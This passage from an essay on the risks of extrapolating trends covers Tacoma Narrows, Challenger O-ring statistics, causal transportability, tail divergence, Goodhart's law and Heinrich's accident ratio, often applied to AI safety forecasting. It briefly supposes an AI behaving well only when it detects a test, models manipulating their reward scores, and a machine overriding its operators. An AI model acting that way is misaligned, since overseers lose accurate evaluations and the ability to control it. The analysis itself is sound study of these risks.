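Life tests usually extrapolate from harsh conditions to mild ones. Builders of record-breaking structures have to extrapolate from mild conditions to harsher ones, where a new mechanism is more likely to appear. AISC (2006), the American steel construction institute, gives the example of the welded Liberty ships of the Second World War, some of which broke up in conditions that would not have threatened riveted ships. A crack in a riveted hull tends to stop at the edge of a plate, but welding joins the plates into one continuous piece of steel, so the crack can keep going.

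Suspension bridges went through a similar change in the early twentieth century. Deep trusses had usually kept their decks from bending under traffic. Engineers then correctly calculated that the cables of a long, heavy bridge provide much of the stiffness it needs, because a load has to lift or shift a great weight to change the cables' shape. This meant that a deck could be much thinner than engineers had supposed. The George Washington Bridge opened in New York in 1931 with no stiffening truss, and its weight kept it steady.

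| Bridge | Opened | Main span (feet) | Depth of deck stiffening (feet) | Depth as a fraction of span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg | 1903 | 1,600 | 40 | 1/40 |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 1/168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 1/209 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 1/350 |

Washington State's engineers had planned a 25-foot-deep truss for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Leon Moisseiff, a consultant who had worked on several major suspension bridges, proposed 8-foot-deep girders instead, which were cheaper and strong enough according to the accepted theory. The deck was also only 39 feet wide, because the bridge was expected to carry little traffic. The bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940, four months after opening, in a wind of about 42 miles an hour.

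The designers had allowed for a much stronger wind, but they treated it as a steady sideways push. When a thin deck twists, it changes the flow of air around it, and above a certain wind speed the air pushes the deck in the direction it is already moving. In an invented example, a twisting deck loses 4 per cent of its energy to friction in each cycle, and the wind adds 0.1 per cent for each mile per hour. At 30 miles an hour the deck loses a net 1 per cent per cycle, and the twisting dies away. At 42 miles an hour it gains 0.2 per cent per cycle, so at five seconds a cycle the energy doubles about every half hour. In every observation below 40 miles an hour, the twisting would die away.

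A heavier, wider or stiffer deck has a higher threshold, which is why the earlier bridges had given so little trouble. Each success was good evidence that a somewhat thinner deck could carry its loads, but it had little bearing on the wind speed at which that deck would start to twist itself apart.

Wind had already wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including the one at Wheeling, on the Ohio River, in 1854. Later builders made bridges stiffer and heavier, and collapses became rare. By the 1930s, designers were studying a record made up mostly of bridges that had been stiff enough. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, finds that engineers paid least attention to the lessons of past failures during long periods of rapid progress, such as the growth of bridges between the 1840s and the 1930s.

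### A collapse every thirty years?

Paul Sibly studied several collapses, including Tacoma Narrows, for his 1977 doctoral thesis. In American Scientist, Petroski quotes him describing these as failures due to "the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures to fit new situations". Sibly and his adviser, A. C. Walker, found that the collapses happened when spans were growing, structures were becoming more slender, engineers were more confident in their analysis or safety margins were shrinking, and usually several of these at once.

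They also noticed that the bridges failed about thirty years apart. Discover lists the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the West Gate in Melbourne in 1970, which leaves gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. The proposed explanation is that a new generation of engineers takes about thirty years to replace the one that remembers the last disaster. In the terms used earlier, caution mediates the relationship between a bridge's size and its safety. In the size-and-effort model, effort stopped growing with size, whereas here it shrinks as successes accumulate.

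The objection is that five selected collapses are weak evidence. Suppose major bridges had fallen at random, on average once every five years. Starting from any one collapse, the chance of another between 27 and 33 years later, a window of seven calendar years, would be 1 − e^(−7/5), or 75 per cent. The chance of four such steps in a row would be about 32 per cent. That is for a single starting point and a single interval, and the chance of finding a pattern rises if someone tries many of each.

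Sibly did have a criterion for choosing his cases, which narrows the field but also excludes collapses that had other causes. One of these was the Silver Bridge at Point Pleasant, West Virginia, which fell in 1967 and killed 46 people. The official finding, reproduced in US Deadly Events' *Silver Bridge Collapse*, was that a crack had grown over 40 years through stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue. When the bridge was designed in 1927, nobody knew these processes could affect such a structure. A list of every major collapse would include this one and would look less regular. Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, also raises the possibility that the cycle is a coincidence.

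Petroski used the pattern to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically somewhere in the world around 2000, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*. (In a cable-stayed bridge, straight cables run directly from the towers to the deck.) American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004) gave footbridges as the latest example of the cycle. The best known of these, London's Millennium Bridge, swayed when crowds walked across it in June 2000 and closed after two days for modifications, but it didn't fall and it wasn't cable-stayed. Discover suggested that the predicted collapse might have come seven years late, when a highway bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, but that was a steel truss bridge. If both events count as successes for the forecast, it is hard to see what would have counted as a failure.

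Sibly and Walker's account of how success erodes safety margins is more persuasive than the thirty-year pattern of bridge failures, and doesn't depend on it. The Tacoma Narrows collapse supports the account in detail, since the theory and the cost saving behind the design are known and the deck's proportions had no precedent. The account gives engineers a reason to look for new failure mechanisms whenever a design becomes more slender, however long it has been since the last failure.

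### Cold O-rings

The Challenger forecast had little data to draw on. The shuttle had flown 24 times before, but the boosters from one flight were lost at sea, leaving 23 sets of O-rings to examine. The managers looked only at the seven flights with damage, and the plot of those flights was roughly U-shaped. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had three damaged O-rings, and the warmest of the seven, at 75°F, had two. The rise at the warm end was the plot's most misleading feature and depended on a single O-ring. Cherry wonders whether the managers would have noticed the effect of temperature if the flight at 75°F had damaged only one.

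Simonoff (1999) lists all 23 flights in a course handout, so the prediction test can be run on them. Suppose an analyst had set aside the four flights below 65°F and studied the other 19. Three of those had damage, at an average temperature of 71.7°F, compared with 72.1°F for the undamaged flights, so the analyst would have found almost no trend. All four cold flights had damage. At the warmer flights' rate of three in 19, the expected number was less than one, and the chance of damage on all four was about one in 1,600. The forecast from the warmer flights failed when extended 13 degrees, from 66°F to 53°F, and the launch required extending it another 22 degrees.

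Including the cold flights gives a curve with a clear slope. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to a 1988 review of shuttle safety, fits a logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line with temperature. Each booster pair had six field joints, the joints between booster segments. For a leak-check pressure of 200 psi, explained below, the odds that the main O-ring in any one of them would erode at t degrees Fahrenheit are

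exp(8.3 − 0.17t).

At 53°F this gives a probability of 0.33, which matches the two eroded joints out of six on that flight. At 31°F it gives 0.95, because the 22-degree drop multiplies the odds by e^(22 × 0.17), or about 42. But the 90 per cent interval for the slope runs from 0.06 to 0.28, which corresponds to multipliers from about 4 to more than 400. The National Research Council gives a 90 per cent interval of 0.5 to 1.0 for the probability at 31°F.

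Both temperature and leak-test pressure had changed between flights. Technicians checked each joint for leaks by pumping air into it, and from early 1984 they used 200 psi in the field joints instead of 50 or 100. The higher pressure could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that as NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints in stages, the share of flights with damage to those joints rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88 per cent.

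All four cold flights had the 200 psi check, and all four had damage. Eleven of the warmer flights in the National Research Council's list had the same check, but only two of them had damaged field joints, so pressure alone probably doesn't explain the damage on the cold flights. The regression likewise finds no statistically significant effect of pressure on field-joint erosion, but the interval is wide enough that going from 50 to 200 psi might have multiplied the odds by 11 or divided them by 6. This uncertainty matters less for the forecast because NASA was going to use 200 psi again, the same pressure as on the cold flights.

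An eroded O-ring does not by itself destroy a shuttle. Hot gas has to get past the first ring, erode the second ring behind it and then make that ring fail too. The National Research Council estimates the first of these steps at 0.292 and the next at 0.286, the latter from just two cases in seven. No second ring had ever failed, so the flights offered no estimate for the last step. Call its probability A. The probability of a field-joint failure somewhere on the mission is

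1 − (1 − 0.95 × 0.292 × 0.286 × A)^6.

If A is 0.25, this is about 11 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 12 per cent. If A is 1, the interval is about 4 to 40 per cent. The calculation is in the appendix only to illustrate the method.

In a 1989 paper, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, whose account of the teleconference Cherry reprints, estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F was at least 13 per cent. They calculated that delaying the launch until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to around 2 per cent.

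In *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal, 1991, *Journal of the American Statistical Association*), Michael Lavine objected that the flight data could not determine the shape of the curve so far from the observed temperatures. For example, a curve could follow the National Research Council's regression down to 53°F and then stay flat, so that a third of the joints erode at any lower temperature. It would fit all 23 flights exactly as well as the original, because the two differ only at temperatures where nobody had flown. With A at 0.25, the flat curve gives a 4 per cent chance of disaster at 31°F, compared with 11 per cent from the original.

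Still, both curves support delaying the launch. At 70°F the same calculation gives about 0.3 per cent, so even the flat curve makes the cold launch about twelve times as dangerous. Defending the launch on these figures would have meant arguing that O-rings start to work better again somewhere below 53°F, and there was no physical reason to think so. Lavine's objection is a reason not to treat 13 per cent as a measurement, but it doesn't affect the much weaker claim that 31°F was more dangerous than 70°F, which was enough to justify waiting.

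A course page from BYU-Idaho fits a logistic regression to shuttle flight data, obtains a probability of 0.9996 at 31°F and concludes that an O-ring failure "was sure to happen". Nearly all of that certainty comes from assuming the logistic shape. The regression also predicts O-ring damage rather than the loss of a shuttle, and all seven flights with damaged field joints landed safely.

Experiments on the O-rings supplied some of the evidence that the flights could not. In early 1985 Morton Thiokol compressed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart at about the rate at which a joint opens during ignition. According to the Presidential Commission, the ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. The test was meant to find out how well the second ring could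 back up the first, so the results bear directly on A, the one number missing from the flight data, and suggest that it gets worse in the cold. The coldest test was also 19 degrees warmer than the launch, but rubber doesn't become springier at freezing temperatures, so the ring was unlikely to do better at launch than it did at 50°F.

Thiokol also had a calculation that ignored one way an O-ring could fail. According to the calculation, a jet of hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and tests showed that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a flight launched at 75°F and found that 0.171 inches of a ring had eroded. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, explained to the Commission that the maximum of 0.090 inches held only if the ring sealed. This ring had never sealed, so gas kept flowing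 past it and eroded far more.

### Which causal relations carry over

The cases so far depend on judging which parts of a relationship will stay the same in new conditions. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal way to make that judgement in *External Validity* (2014). They call a causal relation transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new setting by combining experiments from the old setting with observations from the new one.

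Pearl and Bareinboim's method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The analyst then marks every variable whose causes might work differently in the new setting. By leaving a variable unmarked, the analyst assumes that nothing relevant has changed there. Whether a relation is transportable depends on where the marks fall, and the method includes rules for working this out.

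Suppose a haulage firm in flat country runs an experiment with new brake pads. The brakes fail on one flat trip in 1,000 and on one steep trip in 100. Only a tenth of the trips are steep, so the overall rate is 1.9 failures per 1,000 trips. A firm in the mountains, where 70 per cent of trips are steep, wants to know what to expect. If the two regions differ only in their mix of roads, the answer comes from the formula

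P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where x is fitting the new pads, y is a brake failure, z is the type of road, and the sum runs over the types. The asterisk marks probabilities in the new region. The mountain firm keeps the failure rate for each type of road and replaces the mix with its own, which gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10, or 7.3 failures per 1,000 trips. Copying the flat region's overall rate would have underestimated the danger almost fourfold.

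When z is a mediator, its probability in the new setting must depend on x, so P*(z) becomes P*(z | x). In the earlier example, the forecast failed because the relationship between testing and capability changed. The AI developer raised capability to level 4 but left testing at level 3, so testing no longer rose with capability, although the law connecting capability, testing and accidents still held. Someone who knew that law could have corrected the forecast by inserting the actual amount of testing, but the correlation alone gave no way to do this.

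All of this assumes that steep roads have the same failure rate in both regions. If mountain descents are long enough to overheat the brakes, the difference between regions affects failures directly, and adjusting for the mix of roads won't correct the forecast. The Tacoma Narrows designers in effect left the link between wind and movement unmarked, although the thin deck had changed it. For an AI system that behaves well only when it detects a test, the outcome itself would also need a mark, because moving outside tests could reverse the sign of a measured relationship.

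The formula also needs an estimate for every type of road in the new region. If the flat region had no steep roads, the experiment would give no failure rate for the second term, and the mountain firm would have to get one from somewhere else. NASA was in that position at 31°F. Diagrams can show which quantity is missing, but estimating it takes either a new experiment or a mechanism understood well enough to calculate from.

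## Why the most extreme cases depart from the trend

The most extreme cases on one variable will usually be less extreme on the other, even if the mechanism stays the same and every confounder keeps moving as it did in the data. The tallest basketball players aren't the best ones, and the factory with this year's lowest accident rate probably won't have the lowest rate next year. This happens even when the trend is perfectly steady, so it doesn't show that the trend weakens or reverses at the top.

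### Why the tallest players are not the best

Gregory Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives several examples of extreme cases departing from the trend. NBA players average about 6 feet 7 inches, yet many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves weren't the best players of their time. One explanation is that too much of a helpful trait does harm, since a very tall player might be less agile. Lewis guesses that hidden trade-offs of this kind are common, but he thinks it would be strange if they explained every example, and he shows that the pattern appears even without trade-offs.

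In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and each follow a normal distribution (bell curve). About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average on each trait. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 are three above. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3. Their combined scores are 5.5 and 6, so the richest person probably comes from the less intelligent group, even though that group is poorer on average, with a combined score of 3 compared with 4.

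The general result takes one line of algebra. Measure X and Y in standard deviations from their means, and suppose they have a bivariate normal distribution, so that their scatter plot forms an elliptical cloud. If their correlation is ρ, then

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 that is independent of X. It stands for everything else that affects Y. The variance of Y is then ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, as it should be. For cases with X = x, the average of Z is still zero, so the expected value of Y is ρx, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

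At ρ = 0.8 and x = 4, Y has an expected value of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. For Y to reach 4 as well, Z must be at least (4 − 3.2)/0.6 = 1.33, which has a probability of about 9 per cent. In a population of a million, about 32 people exceed 4 on each variable, but only about five exceed 4 on both.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The formula also works in the other direction, with people at 4 on Y averaging 3.2 on X, so the effect doesn't come from a force pulling extreme cases back towards the average, as the name suggests. The factory with the fewest accidents this year probably has good procedures and was also lucky. Next year it will still have the procedures, but it may not be as lucky.

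Lewis also gives a geometric version. If each variable is an arrow in a space with one dimension per observation, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so a case with a value of 4 on one variable has an expected value of 2 on the other. He calls the cosine R-square, but it is r. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance.

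### What the effect cannot do

When ρ is positive, the expected value of Y, ρx, keeps rising with x. At ρ = 0.8, a case at 4 on X has a higher Y than a case at 3 about 83 per cent of the time. Lewis makes the same point about basketball, where someone choosing between strangers of 6 feet 11 and 6 feet 4 should still bet on the taller one.

Suppose capability and safety were jointly normal across AI systems, with a correlation of 0.8. A system four standard deviations above average in capability would probably not be the safest, but its chance of being less safe than the average system would be about one in 20 million. Even with a correlation of 0.3, that chance would be only about 10 per cent. This divergence at the extremes ("the tails come apart") is therefore too weak to support the argument that the most capable systems will be dangerous.

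A regression line already accounts for the effect, because its slope in these units is ρ. Only a forecaster who expects a case at 4 on X to also be at 4 on Y needs to lower the forecast, to 3.2.

A trend reverses only when something besides regression to the mean is involved, such as a new mechanism like the one that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A regression of basketball skill on height would have given him the highest predicted skill of any player in history. The prediction would have been wrong because of his disorder, which hardly any of the people in the data would have had, and adjusting for regression to the mean would not have corrected it.

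### Extremes that occur together

The normal distribution also implies that joint extremes become rare, which isn't true of every distribution. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, survey ways to measure the difference. The upper tail-dependence coefficient is

λ = lim P(X is in its top fraction q | Y is in its top fraction q) as q → 0.

If X and Y are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, a case in the top tenth on X has a 56 per cent probability of also being in the top tenth on Y. The probability is 38 per cent for the top hundredth and 26 per cent for the top thousandth, and it keeps falling towards zero, as it does for any correlation below 1. But it falls slowly, and 26 per cent is still far above the 0.1 per cent expected if X and Y were independent.

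Now take two normal variables and divide both by the same random number, which is occasionally close to zero. Whenever it is, both results are enormous. With a suitable distribution for the divisor, this gives the bivariate t-distribution, which has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Its tail-dependence coefficient is

λ = 2 t̄(√(α + 1) × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

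where α, the degrees of freedom, is lower for heavier tails, and t̄(u) is the probability that a single t-distributed variable with α + 1 degrees of freedom exceeds u. For α = 4 and ρ = 0.8, λ is about 0.49. However extreme the threshold, a case that exceeds it on one variable has about an even chance of exceeding it on the other. Even at ρ = 0, λ is about 0.08.

Two pairs of variables can have the same correlation of 0.8 and still behave very differently at the extremes. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) traces common errors about correlation to the assumption that what holds for normal and similar distributions holds for all others.

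Heavy tails aren't enough to make extremes coincide. As Frahm and colleagues note, stretching the scale of either variable doesn't change λ as long as the cases stay in the same order, so two normal variables could be given very heavy tails and λ would still be zero. The t-distribution's extremes coincide because the two variables share a divisor. In practice, the shared factor might be a financial panic that makes many share prices fall at once, or an earthquake that damages both a power station's pumps and backup generators.

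λ is hard to estimate because the estimate depends on the few most extreme observations. A higher threshold gives an estimate closer to the limit but leaves fewer cases. A forecaster who doesn't know of a shared cause can rarely tell from the data whether the extremes coincide.

### Correlations in a narrow sample

A correlation also depends on how widely X varies in the sample. Suppose that Y = 0.5X plus independent noise, with both variables again in standard deviations. The correlation is 0.5, and the variance of Y is 0.25 from X and 0.75 from the noise. If a researcher studies a sample in which X has half its usual spread, the part from X falls to 0.0625 while the noise stays at 0.75. X now accounts for 0.0625/0.8125, or 7.7 per cent, of the variance, and the square root of that is a correlation of 0.28. In general, multiplying the spread of X by k changes a correlation r to

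r′ = rk/√(1 − r² + r²k²).

A correlation can be weak in a narrow sample but much stronger in the whole population, an effect called range restriction. This is a particular concern in studies of intelligence, because humans cover a narrow part of the range that AI might cover. If the spread of X doubles, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.76, even though Y still rises by 0.5 for each unit of X. A forecaster projecting a trend therefore needs the slope. A high correlation across a very wide range of systems is also weak evidence that X distinguishes well between the best few.

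Range restriction also explains why trends seem to fade among top performers. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.8 overall, their correlation is only 0.38 among the top 1% on X, because the X values in that group are so close together. The slope is 0.8 both overall and within that group.

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and the same amount of noise at every X. A researcher who uses it to estimate the whole population's correlation from a narrow sample is therefore extrapolating a straight line, with the usual risks.

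### Choosing the highest score

So far nobody has used X to choose anything. But developers and regulators often use a measurable score to select systems, and very strong selection can do more damage than regression to the mean. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

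El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with the model

M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal, M is the score, or proxy, and ξ is the difference between them, which they mostly assume to be independent of G. If ε² is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G, the correlation between M and G is 1/√(1 + ε²). When G and ξ are both normal with mean zero, the expected goal at a score of m is m/(1 + ε²). A correlation of 0.8 makes ε² equal to 0.5625, so each extra point of score brings 0.64 points of the goal, however high the score already is.

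The correlation among the top scorers falls towards zero, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a very weak form of Goodhart's law. This is range restriction again, and it does not harm the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call it benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They also let the goal and error be correlated, and find that the goal still rises without limit as long as its variance is larger than the error's.

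The result changes if the error is sometimes very large. Suppose a regulator tests a million machine designs. True safety has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the test's error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.75. In one test in a thousand, however, a faulty sensor adds ten points to the score. The fault lowers the overall correlation only from 0.80 to 0.78.

| Minimum score for approval | Designs approved | Approved designs with a faulty test | Average true safety of approved designs |
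|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 55,700 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9,200 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1,000 | nearly all | 0.0 |

Raising the minimum required for approval makes the approved machines safer until the minimum reaches about 3. Raising it further mostly selects designs whose tests were faulty, and at 6 the approved designs are no safer than designs picked at random.

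El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for several distributions. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, so that errors above a threshold exceed it by the same average amount whatever the threshold is. Once the minimum score is high enough that every case needs a large error to pass, the good and bad cases that pass exceed the minimum by the same amount on average. The correlation between score and goal among these cases is then exactly zero, and stricter selection has no effect on the goal.

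Under a power law, where very large errors are much more common, the average excess is proportional to the threshold. A case with goal g needs an error of at least m − g to reach a minimum score of m, and its expected score if it passes is

m + (m − g)/(β − 2),

where a smaller β means a heavier tail. For m = 10 and β = 3.5, a case with g = 0 that passes scores 16.7 on average, and a case with g = 1 scores 16.0. Among the cases that pass, the worse ones now score higher. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal rises, then falls back to where it started. If the goal has a power law of its own with a heavier tail than the error's, the opposite happens and the score becomes an almost perfect guide at the top.

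El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough rule, that when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting a fraction of candidates smaller than ε can be harmful. The rule means keeping at least about half the candidates when the correlation is 0.9, and about 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too strict for some of their cases. In one example, where both goal and error follow power laws and ε is 1/256, selection becomes harmful only at about one candidate in four million.

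Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the error is independent of the goal, the effect of extreme selection depends on their tails. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the goal returns to its average but falls no lower. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, selection raises the goal without limit.

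Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are AI models that score another model's answers during its training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set, based on random text, was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the researchers' result for light tails requires errors to be independent of true quality, and they think this is probably not the case in practice.

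When the error is not independent of the goal, selecting for high scores can give worse results than choosing at random. Suppose the regulator's sensor fails only on designs more than one standard deviation less safe than average, because bad machines vibrate and shake it loose. If it still fails in one test in a thousand overall, the correlation is 0.77, almost the same as before. But the designs that score above 6 now have an average safety of −1.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. The error's tail is heavier where the goal is worse, so the highest scores come from the worst cases.

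A forecaster who sees only the overall correlation can't tell these situations apart. Checking whether each of the highest scores is genuine is more useful. For example, the regulator could retest every design above 4 with a new sensor.

### How a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which selecting or aiming for a proxy can fail. One of them, regressional Goodhart, is regression to the mean, which occurs because a high score reflects partly the goal and partly noise. They consider it unavoidable with any imperfect measure. It leaves the direction of the trend unchanged in their model, which uses normal noise, but the other three failures can reverse the trend.

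In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes cases into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The analyst's formula may have been a simplification that fitted only the observed range, as the straight line did for the three imaginary AI systems. Or the relationship itself may differ at extreme values. An instrument might read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, or the process behind the data might change, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of air. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

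Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention changes the relationship between proxy and goal. For example, a company might use a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, then build so many in one place that they slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

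In adversarial Goodhart, someone else exploits the proxy for their own purposes. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns against extrapolating its results because the models it studied weren't capable enough to manipulate the score deliberately, and the trends may break down for models that are.

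*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first complaint seems right. Goodhart wrote about patterns that collapse under pressure, and regression to the mean happens without any pressure. Using one name for all four kinds makes it easy to show that the harmless kind occurs and then assume that one of the harmful kinds will follow.

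### Concepts that part at the extremes

The blogger Scott Alexander extended Lewis's argument from measurements to concepts. In surveys, Scandinavian countries rank as the happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotion, and African countries when people say whether their lives are meaningful. These qualities usually go together, so people learn the word "happy" from cases in which they are all present or all absent, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain.

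Two people can learn the word "happiness" from ordinary cases and form slightly different concepts, one closer to life satisfaction and the other to positive emotion. They will agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and may not notice the difference until someone asks them to compare Costa Rica with Finland. More ordinary examples wouldn't settle the question, because the ranking is the same under both concepts in all of them.

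Alexander thinks the same is true of morality. Utilitarian, religious and rights-based systems all approve of charity and condemn theft, but their ideal worlds have almost nothing in common. He compares them to train lines that share a track through several stations and then run to opposite ends of the map. He doubts that tail divergence fully describes this, because people with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, whereas one moral system's ideal world may be abhorrent by another's standards. The correlation between the systems' judgements would have to turn negative at the extremes, which never happens in the normal model. Alexander also limits the argument to people who, like him, think ethics depends on human concepts of morality. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of those concepts can say that one system was correct all along.

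Measures of safety that agree for ordinary machines can disagree in extreme cases. Ordinary machines that cause few accidents mostly also obey their operators and stop when switched off, so an engineer can use any of these traits as a measure of safety. A machine that prevented accidents by overriding its operators would be very safe by the first measure and unsafe by the others. Before extending a safety trend to such cases, a forecaster would have to decide which measure the trend is about.

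## Judging rare disasters from frequent small failures

Disasters are usually too rare to count, so people trying to prevent them count something more frequent. A factory manager might judge the risk of an explosion from how many workers cut their hands, and an AI developer might judge the risk of a disastrous answer from a test in which every answer was harmless. Both are extrapolating, because the outcome they care about is rarer or more severe than anything in their data.

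### Heinrich's ratio

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, estimated that out of 330 industrial accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety textbooks often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich concluded that minor injuries were the most valuable evidence of what causes accidents, and many safety managers took the ratio to mean that halving the number of small accidents would halve the serious ones.

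Nobody can check the ratio, because nobody has found Heinrich's data. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compares the four editions of the book. The first three describe the source only as "a most interesting and absorbing study". The fourth, published 28 years after the first, puts the number of cases at over 5,000. Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, put it at about 50,000. Heinrich's description of the accidents also changed. In the first edition all 330 had the same cause, in the second they were of the same kind, and by the third they also involved the same person. Manuele doubts that such records existed. If 5,000 accidents followed the ratio, more than 4,500 of them caused no injury, and employers rarely kept files on those.

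Heinrich also counted as "major" any injury that an employer reported to an insurer or the state, and he wrote that most of these were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. Even a correct ratio would therefore give no estimate of deaths, let alone explosions.

The inference from small accidents to disasters also needs the two to share causes. If accidents of type i happen Nᵢ times a year, and each has a probability pᵢ of becoming a disaster, the expected number of disasters is

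Σ Nᵢpᵢ.

The total number of accidents is a good guide to this sum if every type has a similar pᵢ, or if all the types rise and fall together. Suppose a refinery has 95 slips and cuts a year, which can't cause an explosion, and five leaks of flammable vapour, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion. A safety campaign reduces the slips and cuts to 19, while lower spending on maintenance doubles the leaks to ten. Total accidents fall from 100 to 29, but the risk of an explosion doubles from 0.5 to 1 per cent a year.

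### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it after maintenance. Flammable liquid overflowed into a vent stack and out of the stack's top, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, the refinery's injury rate in the previous year was the lowest in its history.

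BP then commissioned a review of its five American refineries from a panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The Baker panel reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials contained and under control. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. Handrails and gloves can reduce those injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing.

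One refinery can't show that injury rates and explosions are unrelated across the industry. But at Texas City, counting more relevant small failures would have warned managers much better than counting injuries did. The Chemical Safety Board found abnormally high pressure or liquid levels in most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, and nobody had investigated these start-ups as near misses.

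### Evidence from insurance claims and mines

American insurance data contradict the idea that small and large accidents fall in proportion. Manuele cites National Council on Compensation Insurance figures showing that the frequency of workers' compensation claims fell by 54.7 per cent between 1991 and 2008. Between 1999 and 2003, the frequency of claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as that of claims below $2,000. Both kinds became less frequent, so the figures don't rule out shared causes, but a manager who inferred the change in serious injuries from the change in minor ones would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Manuele also quotes a 2004 bulletin from the risk-management firm DNV, which claims that managing small incidents well leaves the rate of major accidents unchanged or even slightly higher, but the quoted passage gives no figures.

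Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They compared each mine's accidents in one year with whether anyone died there in the next. The table shows how much one additional accident of each type multiplies the odds of a death, before and after adjusting for the other types and hours worked.

| Type of accident | Considered alone | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
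| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | no significant effect |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | no significant effect |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Hours worked are a confounder because a mine with more workers has more accidents of every kind. Yorio and Moore estimate that doubling the hours multiplies the odds of a death by about 1.7, so the size of the mine accounts for much of the apparent link between small accidents and deaths.

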